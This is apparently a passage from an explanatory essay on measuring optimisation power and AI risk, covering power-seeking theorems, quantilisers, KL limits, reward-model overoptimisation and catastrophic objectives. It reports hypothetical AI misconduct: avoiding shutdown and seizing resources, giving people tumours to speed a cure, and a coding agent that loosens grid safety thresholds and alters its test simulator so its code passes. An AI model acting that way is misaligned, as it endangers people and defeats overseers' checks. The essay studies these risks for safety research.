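Harmful means can also produce a small gain in speed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell in which a superintelligent system must cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives every living person tumours so that it can test millions of compounds at once. Even if this brought the cure forward by only a week, it would be the better plan by the stated objective.

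Read more charitably, Armstrong may mean that the AI is barely better than humans at every problem, including persuasion and war, and so couldn't overpower them. This is more plausible, but it still leaves some reason to worry. People with ordinary abilities have done one another a great deal of harm. Small advantages can also accumulate. If an AI has a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent contests, it has about a 98% chance of winning more than half of them.

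### When a small gain is reassuring

Armstrong's conclusion holds if the AI's side effects are small. For example, a route planner that can only print a list of streets may produce a route that is extremely hard to find but only 0.1% shorter than the old one. The change is no cause for concern as long as the drivers can see that the new route is safe.

It can also hold when more effort has a cost to the optimiser. Let p be the chance of success under the present plan and p′ the chance under a more elaborate one. Let V be the utility of success minus that of failure, and c the cost of the extra effort in the same units. An optimiser that maximises expected utility moves to the elaborate plan only if

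(p′ − p) × V > c

In the coin example, the left-hand side is about a millionth. If the AI's objective subtracts even a hundred-thousandth for the energy in a Dyson sphere, the AI leaves the Sun alone. The best defence of Armstrong's reassurance is that a very small penalty is enough to stop an AI that has almost nothing left to gain.

But a harm deters an AI only if it counts in the AI's own objective. The loss of sunlight would be an immense harm to people, but it wouldn't matter to an AI that cares only about vaporising a coin. People may not be able to deter that AI with threats either. Once it has vaporised the coin, it has only the chance to keep checking left to lose, and it would lose that by stopping anyway, so it loses nothing by trying. An AI that wants ten paperclips every year has more to lose, since a fight with humans could put next year's paperclips at risk.

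The reading group's notes list some preferences that make large investments less attractive: aversion to risk, a short time horizon, and goals that take few resources to satisfy. One participant proposed other limits, such as capping the AI's computing cycles, energy use and the area it may touch, or letting it stop once it is 89 to 95% certain. Under that last rule, vaporising the coin would be enough for the AI to stop. The participant acknowledged that Bostrom discusses very similar limits at length and still concludes that constraining the AI would be extremely difficult.

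Another participant thought it would be enough to tell an AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or preventing the world from going on as usual. The participant argued that if an AI can't understand the rest of that instruction, there is no reason to think it understands "make ten paperclips". That seems right, but an AI may understand what somebody meant and still pursue the goal it actually has, a point made in the notes about a different example.

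More power might itself be a disadvantage. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models this with an economy in which the distribution of power, rather than voluntary exchange, determines who gets resources. In a wide range of circumstances, a superintelligence that makes paperclips chooses to limit its own capabilities. This result narrows the conditions under which the model predicts the destruction of humanity, but doesn't rule it out. It also conflicts with the usual picture of a paperclip maker, for which more capability is always better.

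### Why strong search might do harm

The coin AI might be an oddity, but the general case for worrying about strong optimisers rests on the broader claim that plans which achieve demanding goals tend to use up things people need. Bostrom argues that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosophical paper about this argument, sets it beside Yudkowsky's aphorism that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

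An agent's final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants as means. Philosophers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that agents with very different final goals will seek energy, money, information and survival, because these are useful means to so many ends.

In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built one of the earliest formal models of the idea. Its simplest version, the Bit Universe, consists of regions with the same number of bits. Each bit is 1 (unspent), 0 (spent) or X (disordered). The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1 anywhere else. The agent gives each region a weight and tries to maximise the weighted number of 1s over time.

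Suppose humans live in a region with a thousand 1s and a weight of 1, while another region has a thousand 0s and a weight of 1.01. If the agent leaves everything alone, it gets a value of 1,000 in each period. If it burns every 1 in the human region and uses the energy in the other region, it gets 1,010. The second plan is a version of Armstrong's "tiny bit better" solution with explicit side effects: it is only 1% better by the agent's objective, but it leaves humans with nothing but disordered bits.

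Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that the agent won't leave the human region alone, whatever its weights are. If it values that region highly, it will fill the region with 1s, which may not be what the inhabitants want either. They write that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and that the agent "steers the universe into an extreme of configuration space". Of the arguments here, this comes closest to deriving harm from strong search itself, because an extreme arrangement is improbable by default and most extremes would be bad places for people to live.

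Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the claims about human preferences go well beyond the theorems. The theorems show only that an agent will strip a region of resources if it values the gain elsewhere more than the loss, which isn't very surprising. The weights on each region come from outside the model, presumably from human designers. If the designers give the human region the largest weight, the agent moves resources into it.

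Thorstad also suggests ways to make such an agent less willing to sacrifice humans. It could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². In the example with two regions, stripping the human region gains only 1%, so multiplying by γ stops the agent from preferring it once γ falls below 1,000/1,010, or about 0.99. The same penalty would do far less to deter an agent that expected a million times as much from the plan, and it relies on the agent estimating γ honestly and accurately.

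### What the theorems leave unproved

Thorstad argues that the standard argument conflates several claims. An agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would be useful to Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because other things matter to him too. And an agent that does pursue power to some extent needn't pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Thorstad uses the name "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" for the claim that many kinds of agent would go that far. The argument for an existential threat depends on this claim, and he doesn't think anyone has established it.

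Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems on the subject in 2021. They define an agent's power as its average ability to achieve goals, and show that for most ways of assigning rewards to states, having more options gives at least as much power. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a region with nine other states and stay in any one of them for ever. If we assign ten different long-run rewards to these ten states at random, shutdown gets the highest in only one case out of ten, so "most" agents would avoid it.

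In the 2026 paper, Thorstad raises three objections to using this result as an argument for catastrophe. The first is that the result concerns shutdown, and an agent might want to stay switched on to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents will also accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they don't prove it.

In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave, filled with harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ninety states and the outside world nine, the highest reward lies in Dreamland ten times out of eleven. By the same count, most agents would go there and stay, so designers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. But if a clever agent would see that its states are much alike and not be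 tempted, we can learn little about shutdown by counting states either.

This seems a strong objection to counting states. The improbability measure has a similar problem when somebody adds more bad options to a list. Both numbers depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities, which may have nothing to do with how an agent will act.

The remaining objection is that the theorem counts possible agents regardless of how likely each one is. Someone who could help an old lady across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these four outcomes make a crime the best option, but this doesn't mean that a normal person only narrowly escaped wanting to commit one. Upbringing and character make some values far more likely than others, and Thorstad expects training to do the same for an intelligent AI.

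The main question is how far training can be relied on. Thorstad grants that AI systems do learn goals their designers didn't intend. One system that had to open chests with keys in a simple game began to collect keys for their own sake, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But Thorstad thinks such errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on more varied material. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a now outdated language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. The model refused and gave the correct moral reasons.

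An answer like this is good evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what a system would do with the power to act, because an agent may know what people want without wanting it. Thorstad acknowledges this distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation, and argues that those who predict catastrophe must show that AI systems will be badly deficient in one of them. This is a fair criticism of the theorems, which don't address how training shapes goals, but it doesn't show that strong optimisers are safe.

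### How much power an agent with unknown goals will seek

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the idea of convergence. The paper describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent can bring about. One situation gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. The agent maximises expected utility, but its utility function is unknown, so Tarsney draws one at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike.

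Consider an agent with random goals that can take either of two paths. The more powerful path lets it choose freely among three outcomes, and the other among only two of them. If the utilities are all different, the outcome missing from the shorter list is the agent's favourite a third of the time, and it then takes the more powerful path. Otherwise both paths are equally good and it picks between them at random, so overall it takes the more powerful path two thirds of the time. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is always more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent can do better whatever it wants, it chooses the larger set with probability 1.

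Survival and free information fit this definition, with a little idealisation. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, so it keeps the options it would have had if destroyed. An agent that receives information can still ignore it. This is why the coin AI's endless checking makes sense, as long as checking is free.

The prediction is weaker when a choice involves giving something up, as most real choices do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two kinds of power over them. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

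| Agent's utilities | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of favouring one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Tarsney generalises the example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict, for every distribution of goals that meets the paper's conditions, which of two situations a random agent is more likely to choose, so the prediction requires some knowledge of the agent's goals.

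Predictions become firmer when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney notes exceptions where the agent already expects something very good without seeking power, or would have to give up too much to seek it. Armstrong's reassurance holds in these cases. An AI that can already get 99.9% of what it wants won't take a 1% risk of losing everything to get the rest, although it may pursue the rest if it loses nothing by doing so.

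The result predicts much less in a world with many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for absolute power and pursuing it is very risky. Tarsney also leaves open whether one agent's power comes at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept whatever toppings another proposed, each has absolute power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer, power is at least partly competitive, so agents that seek it will tend to disempower others.

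Tarsney's results support part of the danger inference. If an agent might gain decisive power and we know very little about its goals, it is reasonable to expect it to be somewhat attracted to power. The evidence for this comes from the agent's opportunities, and a record of improbable results adds to it only to the extent that it shows the agent could exploit those opportunities. Tarsney's results don't establish that advanced AI will be catastrophic, and the paper doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals.

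### Winning against opposition

If danger depends partly on whether people can stop an optimiser, a better measure might score how well it does while people try to stop it. In the comments on *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong used this idea to answer the objection about exhaustive search. A simple algorithm may do extremely well when left alone, but its optimisation power drops close to zero if competent agents try to derail it. Another participant proposed putting several optimisers in a room and seeing which is left at the end, or what state the room is in. This would give a useful ranking only if optimisers with a much higher rank beat those with a much lower rank almost every time.

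Armstrong later asked what a system's optimisation power would be "given that humans want to stop it from achieving its goals". He saw that a powerful system with nearly unachievable goals would still score very low, and wondered whether the difference between its opposed and ordinary scores might be more useful. But the difference is 2 bits both for a system that falls from 40 bits to 38 when opposed and for one that falls from 2 bits to zero. It is also close to zero for the would-be poet of Andromeda, who scores close to zero either way.

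The score also depends on whether the default distribution includes opposition to the AI. If the default is an ordinary toss, the coin AI scores 1 bit even if it defeats everyone who tries to stop it. If the default includes people who work to make the coin land heads and would fail only once in a million times, the AI's success scores 20 bits. The second score is a better measure of the AI's strength. But few people would care enough to defend the coin, whereas they would try to prevent the Dyson sphere, so a test of whether the AI can be stopped has to include their opposition.

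Bostrom's list of "superpowers", which *Superintelligence 8* summarises, is closer to what such a test would need. It includes strategic planning to overcome opposition, social manipulation, hacking and military technology. Bostrom defines these abilities relative to other agents, so a hacking skill that is a superpower today might not be one once defences improve. Even so, success against opposition isn't always alarming. Deep Blue did no harm to the world chess champion it beat, although he was doing everything the rules allowed to stop it.

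Scoring an AI's success also requires knowing its goal. One commenter on Armstrong's post said that for a hostile AI only its own goal matters, and that nobody knows how to extract this rigorously. Another suggested trying every possible goal and keeping the one with the highest score, but noted that everyone would then appear to have the goal of making the laws of physics hold, and to be achieving it perfectly.

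### Distance from the status quo

Armstrong's original suggestion, to run low-impact measures in reverse, doesn't require knowing the AI's goal. A measure of departure from the status quo could detect the Dyson sphere, which isn't part of the coin objective.

Much depends on the measure of distance from the default. KL divergence fails because it can assign a far larger distance to a harmless change than to a catastrophic one. If a printer that produces ten million random bits by default is made to print only zeros, the divergence is ten million bits, whereas raising the chance of a nuclear launch from one half to certainty gives a divergence of 1 bit.

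A participant in the same discussion proposed explaining danger by changes in entropy instead. On this view, an asteroid strike is dangerous because it could greatly increase the entropy on Earth, and a powerful optimiser is dangerous because it could greatly decrease it. Others objected that an optimiser might be trying to increase entropy, and that something could be very good at increasing entropy without being clever. Still, an asteroid can kill as many people as a hostile AI, even though it has no preferences and therefore gets no optimisation score.

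A measure could count observable changes, such as those in temperature, land use, or who controls the electricity supply. It would detect the asteroid and the sphere but not the printer. It would also count the end of malaria as a very large change, so a high score would be better treated as a reason to look closely than as evidence of danger. Somebody would have to choose which changes count and how much, and the measure would track danger only if that choice reflected what harms people.

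## What a limit on search guarantees

A count of bits can support a firm claim about harm if it limits the search beforehand rather than scoring the result afterwards. In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a design with such a limit, called a quantiliser, which ranks the available actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q under a default distribution. A maximiser would take the best action. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, suggests a default that weights each action by how likely a human is to take it.

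### The 2^b bound

Let D(a) be the default probability of action a, and let q = 2^-b. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction q and rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action entirely inside the top fraction therefore has probability D(a)/q, and one that straddles the cut-off has less. So no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q = 2^b.

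The same limit applies to any event that the actions might cause. If action a leads to some harm with probability h(a), then

Q(harm) = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ 2^b × Σ D(a)h(a) = 2^b × D(harm)

where Q is the quantiliser's distribution. The derivation doesn't use the utility function or say what the harm is, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought of. It does assume that an action is equally dangerous whether the default process or the quantiliser chooses it.

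Suppose a harm has a default probability of one in a billion. A limit of 10 bits keeps its probability below about one in a million, and a limit of 20 bits keeps it below about one in a thousand. A limit of 30 bits allows the probability to increase by a factor of 1.07 billion, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, though the harm might still be very unlikely.

A low improbability score offers no such protection. The AI that vaporised a coin and built a Dyson sphere scored just under 1 bit because the measure covered only the coin. A 1-bit quantiliser with the same goal, using people's ordinary behaviour as its default, would be at most twice as likely as people are to start building a Dyson sphere.

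A similar limit applies to choosing the best of N random draws. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its default probability. Choosing the best of 1,024 draws therefore gives the same 10-bit guarantee as a quantiliser. For very rare harms, searching this way takes a lot of computation before the guarantee stops being informative, since 30 bits requires about a billion draws.

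Taylor also proved that the quantiliser gets the most expected utility of any strategy that raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 2^b. It raises the probability of the best action by that factor, then the next best, until the probabilities sum to one. A strategy that breaks the limit on even one action risks a worse loss, because all the hidden harm might lie in that action. For example, a maximiser that picks one of a billion equally likely actions makes that action a billion times as likely as before.

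An agent that only wants a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. A quantiliser could too, but if people almost never build maximisers, the bound keeps the quantiliser from building them much more often than people do.

### A default that is already safe

The bound on risk is a multiple of the default's risk. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster once in a thousand times, 10 bits of search raise the bound above 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. A default that treats all control signals to a car as equally likely would usually wreck the car, and choosing from the top 1% of those signals might still be dangerous. The behaviour of careful drivers is a much better default.

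Basing a quantiliser on predictions of human behaviour also has problems. A very good predictor might assign almost all the probability to one action, which would leave the quantiliser almost nothing else to choose from. A poor predictor gives more variety, but some of it comes from the predictor's mistakes and not from anything a person would do.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, divides the true value of an action into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. Suppose the implicit part is never positive and costs k on average under the default. The expected true value of the quantiliser's choice is then at least

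(average explicit reward in the top fraction) − 2^b × k

Each extra bit doubles the possible loss, so it is worth having only if it adds enough explicit reward. The table applies the formula to the four earlier curves for the value at b bits, with k = 0.001 in each curve's own units.

| Distribution of explicit reward | Limit with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value at that limit | Guaranteed value at 20 bits |
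|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (evenly spread from 0.98 to 1) | 1.7 bits | 0.994 | −1,048 |
| Normal | 8.3 bits | 2.7 | −1,044 |
| Exponential | 10 bits | 6.9 | −1,034 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 19.9 bits | 1,000 | 999 |

On the bounded curve, extra search adds almost no value, so almost none of it is worthwhile. This gives Armstrong's complaint a practical use. If more bits bring only a tiny gain in value, a designer can give them up with little loss and keep the protection that a limit on search provides.

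The guarantee weakens when the implicit reward can be positive. Ordinary actions may do much unnoticed harm and an equal amount of unnoticed good, and a quantiliser may multiply the harm and lose the good. If the good can be as large as c, the guarantee falls by a further (2^b − 1) × c, which is 1,023 at 10 bits with c = 1. Carey proves that when the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only imitating the default has any guarantee.

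Carey also tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. In Hopper, the explicit reward was for leaning forward, but the true aim was to keep moving forward without falling. An agent trained only on the explicit reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilisers, which imitated the best of 3,835 demonstrations, did better. They also beat the reward-trained agents in the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game. But only the Hopper quantiliser that used the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse. Only the pinball game met the theorem's conditions. The results of these small experiments agree with the theory that a quantiliser limits losses but does not guarantee a gain.

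Repeated decisions weaken the limit further. Twenty decisions limited to 10 bits each allow 200 bits in total. Taylor imagined a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, with each equally likely by default. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. Each trade can at most double in probability, but a million doublings can raise the probability of a particular dangerous program from 2^-1,000,000 to 1.

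The quantiliser could avoid this by drawing a complete plan for all million minutes from the top fraction, but the whole plan would then have only the few bits previously allowed for a single decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to a standard model of sequential decisions and gives an algorithm that finds the policy in polynomial time. It assumes that hidden harm adds up step by step, which fails in Taylor's example because no single trade does any harm. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, which seems fair.

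### Average bits and maximum bits

AI developers more often limit the KL divergence between a trained model and the model they started from. This limits the average rise in the outputs' probabilities, measured in bits, whereas a quantiliser limits the maximum rise. A quantiliser with a 10-bit limit therefore also keeps the average to at most 10 bits, but a KL limit of 10 bits allows the probabilities of some outputs to rise by far more.

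Suppose an optimiser raises an event's probability from p to r. The cheapest way is to multiply everything inside the event by r/p and everything outside it by (1 − r)/(1 − p). This costs

KL = r log₂(r/p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − r)/(1 − p))

When p is very small, the number of bits required is almost exactly r × log₂(1/p) − H(r). Here H(r) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability r, which is at most 1 bit.

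Raising an event's probability from p = 2^-1000 to r = 1% requires a KL divergence of 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.08, or 9.92 bits, so a limit of 10 bits allows it. The event becomes about 2^993 times as likely, but the KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over outcomes, and the event occurs only 1% of the time.

| Default probability of the harm | Highest probability with a maximum of 10 bits | Highest probability with an average of 10 bits |
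|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 55% |
| One in a billion | One in a million | 37% |
| 2^-1000 | 2^-990 | 1% |

The last column gives the worst case, which an optimiser would approach only if its objective rewarded the harm enough. An average limit still helps a little, because it keeps the probability of harm below (budget + 1)/log₂(1/p), where p is the default probability. But this bound depends on p only through its logarithm, so making the default a thousand times safer lowers the bound very little.

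A KL penalty can limit how much more likely any event becomes when rewards are bounded. If an optimiser maximises λ times its expected reward minus the KL divergence in nats, the solution is the exponential reweighting behind Garrabrant's measure, with a factor of e^(λ × reward). When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no event can become more than e^λ times as likely, so λ = 6.93 gives the same cap as a limit of 10 bits. There is no such cap if the reward has no upper limit.

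### When the search uses a proxy

An objective that leaves out some harms is one example of a proxy objective, which only approximates what people want. When an optimiser searches on a proxy, the bits measure how improbable the result is by the proxy's ranking, and the true value may not rise with them. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, describes this risk.

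Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

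The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the results:

Best of n responses: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Past the peak, further search makes the true result worse even as the proxy's score keeps rising.

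The researchers chose the first formula after trying up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. At 60,000 responses, the KL divergence is about 10 nats, or 14.4 bits. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence, and acted much like stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings.

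Reinforcement learning increased KL divergence far more than best-of-n did for a similar amount of optimisation. *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum post on the work, therefore rejects KL divergence as a reliable way to compare the optimisation power of different methods. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter the model's behaviour. The event that rises from 2^-1000 to 1% is an extreme case of this.

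### Ordinary errors and heavy-tailed ones

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the proxy equals the true value plus a random error. If both follow independent normal distributions, the average true value at a given proxy score rises in proportion to

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

When the true value and the proxy's error have equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy is, on average, a gain in true value. A result that scores 100 bits on the proxy then has an average true value 8.1 standard deviations above the mean. A search on the true objective would reach that value with 52 bits. The other 48 bits add no true value, but the average true value never falls as the proxy score rises. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore have another cause, such as errors with a different distribution.

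Heavy-tailed errors, in which huge values are rare but more common than under a normal distribution, can produce a decline. Suppose the true value is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error independently follows the Pareto curve with exponent 2.

| Proxy score | Improbability by the proxy (bits) | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 | 0.003 |

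A moderately high score is partly due to a good true value. A score of 1,000 is almost certainly due to a huge error, because a normally distributed true value is practically never close to 1,000. Increasing the search from 4 bits to 20 therefore loses nearly everything the first 4 bits gained.

A KL limit doesn't prevent this. As with Garrabrant's measure on the Pareto curve, an optimiser can raise the average proxy score by any amount, while barely increasing the KL divergence, by very occasionally drawing outputs from far out in the tail. The average true value doesn't change. This can happen only if the tail falls more slowly than any exponential, outputs with huge errors are no better than others, and the optimiser can find those outputs. Kwa and colleagues (2024) studied when this failure, known as catastrophic Goodhart, is likely in training on human feedback.

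In this model, the true value falls back to its default average but no lower. An optimiser does worse than the default when large errors tend to come with real harm, for instance if the surest way to get a high score from a reward model is to deceive the person reading the response.

Later experiments found the same rise and fall with direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on people's preferences in one step, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the stand-in for true value and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Penalising long responses, which such models tend to produce, didn't solve the problem.

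Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of feedback can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. The optimiser has a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons between pairs of responses, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. They proved that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

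σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

When the KL budget K is expressed as b bits, the part that depends on it is 1.18σ√b, the usual growth for a normal distribution. The other part is a ceiling set by the feedback. If every response is relevant, a thousand comparisons limit the gain to 3.9σ and a million limit it to 5.4σ, however large the KL budget. Doubling the number of comparisons makes roughly one more bit of search useful.

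The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and fit them better than curves that grow in proportion to the number of comparisons or to its square root. The theorem gives a ceiling for the best possible use of the feedback, so it doesn't predict how far the true reward falls when an optimiser goes beyond that ceiling. The theoretical model also treats responses as unrelated, although a real reward model can learn something about one response from another.

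### A nearly correct objective in the limit

Two papers from 2026 analyse what happens as optimisation of a flawed objective becomes extremely strong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser by a power k. At k = 0 the optimiser leaves the default distribution unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of its target never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability goes to states whose target value is close to the highest available. The Boltzmann optimiser, for example, reweights each state's default probability by a factor of e^(k × target value). Every state must have a nonzero default probability.

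Designers train an agent until its objective passes a test of agreement with human values, then let it optimise the world. An objective is called catastrophic if, for every default distribution and every kind of optimiser, expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as k grows.

In the railway example, two trains approach a junction and the agent controls two switches. Both trains can go straight, either can turn alone, or both can turn, in which case they crash.

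| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, but wrong about the one where an error does the most harm. The researchers prove that if humans regard no state as perfect (a value of 1), a catastrophic objective can pass any test that allows even one wrong state. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so agreement on 99.9999% of them isn't enough to rule one out. If humans regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic objective must also be wrong about each of those, so the test can be less strict.

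The theorem concerns the limit, and moderate power can be much better. Suppose the trains crash one time in a thousand by default and the other three settings are equally likely. A Boltzmann optimiser with the agent's values then gives these results:

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 0.88 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
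| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

A quantiliser that draws from the top 33.4%, a limit of 1.6 bits, sends both trains straight 99.7% of the time and achieves 0.90. With a limit of 10 bits, it always crashes them, because the top thousandth of the default consists entirely of the crash. Cross and colleagues suggest using quantilisers to limit the pressure on a flawed objective.

For a Boltzmann optimiser whose target lies between 0 and 1, no event becomes more than e^k times as likely, so a small power k gives some protection. But the definition also allows an optimiser that jumps to the best state at any k above zero. The power k is not a number of bits, and it can't be used to compare different kinds of optimiser.

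If states vary continuously, an objective can match human values almost everywhere and still have a narrow spike at the worst state, so no test that allows any disagreement rules out catastrophe. Including everything people value in the objective may not help either. For example, a restaurant's agent might value both meals served and customer satisfaction, as its owners do, but give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

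These theorems prove that catastrophic objectives exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. The researchers acknowledge this, and expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The railway test also samples settings evenly. An engineer would check for the crash first, which helps with known disasters but not with those nobody has imagined.

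### Between random behaviour and full optimisation

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would have to supply to make a highly capable agent safe. In their model, an agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The designers' true reward lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it.

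The researchers compare two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do with no information about the environment or the designers' wishes. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best result of fully optimising a reward unrelated to the true one, which might leave the world unrecognisable. They assume the first baseline is much better than the second, and call performance catastrophic if it falls below some threshold V between the two. So the safety of random behaviour is an assumption about the setting, built into the definition of catastrophe.

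They then prove that a proxy which keeps a fully capable agent at or above V must contain at least

(1/a) × KL(V‖ε)

bits of information about the true reward. Here a is the greatest probability, averaged over environments, with which an agent could bring about any particular outcome. The number ε is the second baseline plus half a standard deviation, and the KL divergence is between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and ε. If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, the divergence is about 4 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being within reach, the designers must supply at least 4 billion bits.

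We divide by a because the agent may be unable to bring about a particular good outcome, so the proxy has to identify enough good outcomes that at least one is likely to be possible.

In the paper's example, a coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent making random changes would probably never get its code accepted. Designers could forbid these two tricks once they knew about them, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

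Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They limit the agent with a KL penalty that keeps its policy choice close to the best uninformed ones. However little information the designers can supply, the agent does better than the uninformed baseline with some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure. The theorem requires only that some of these uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. When the conditions for catastrophe also hold, a middle level of capability beats both random behaviour and full optimisation, as it did on the railway.

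The most questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, learning that one blackout is terrible would teach the agent nothing about a second blackout an hour later. The researchers extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but they still treat the groups as unrelated, and they acknowledge that other forms of generalisation need more work. People learn what others want largely by generalising, and to the extent that an AI can do the same, it may need to be told far less than 4 billion bits.

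The model also assumes that the outcomes within the agent's reach carry no information about which outcomes are good. Designers set the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, so they can't correct the agent as they watch it work, and the agent can't ask them questions. The researchers recommend studying both kinds of interaction. They also note that many current systems stop learning before release and don't explicitly maximise a reward afterwards, so the theorem may not describe them.

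Goldilocks' Law is also limited because it proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. The improvement may be tiny, and designers who already have a proxy can't use the theorem to find the right level of pressure. They would have to increase the pressure gradually and measure true value as they go, which is safe only if the harm also appears gradually.
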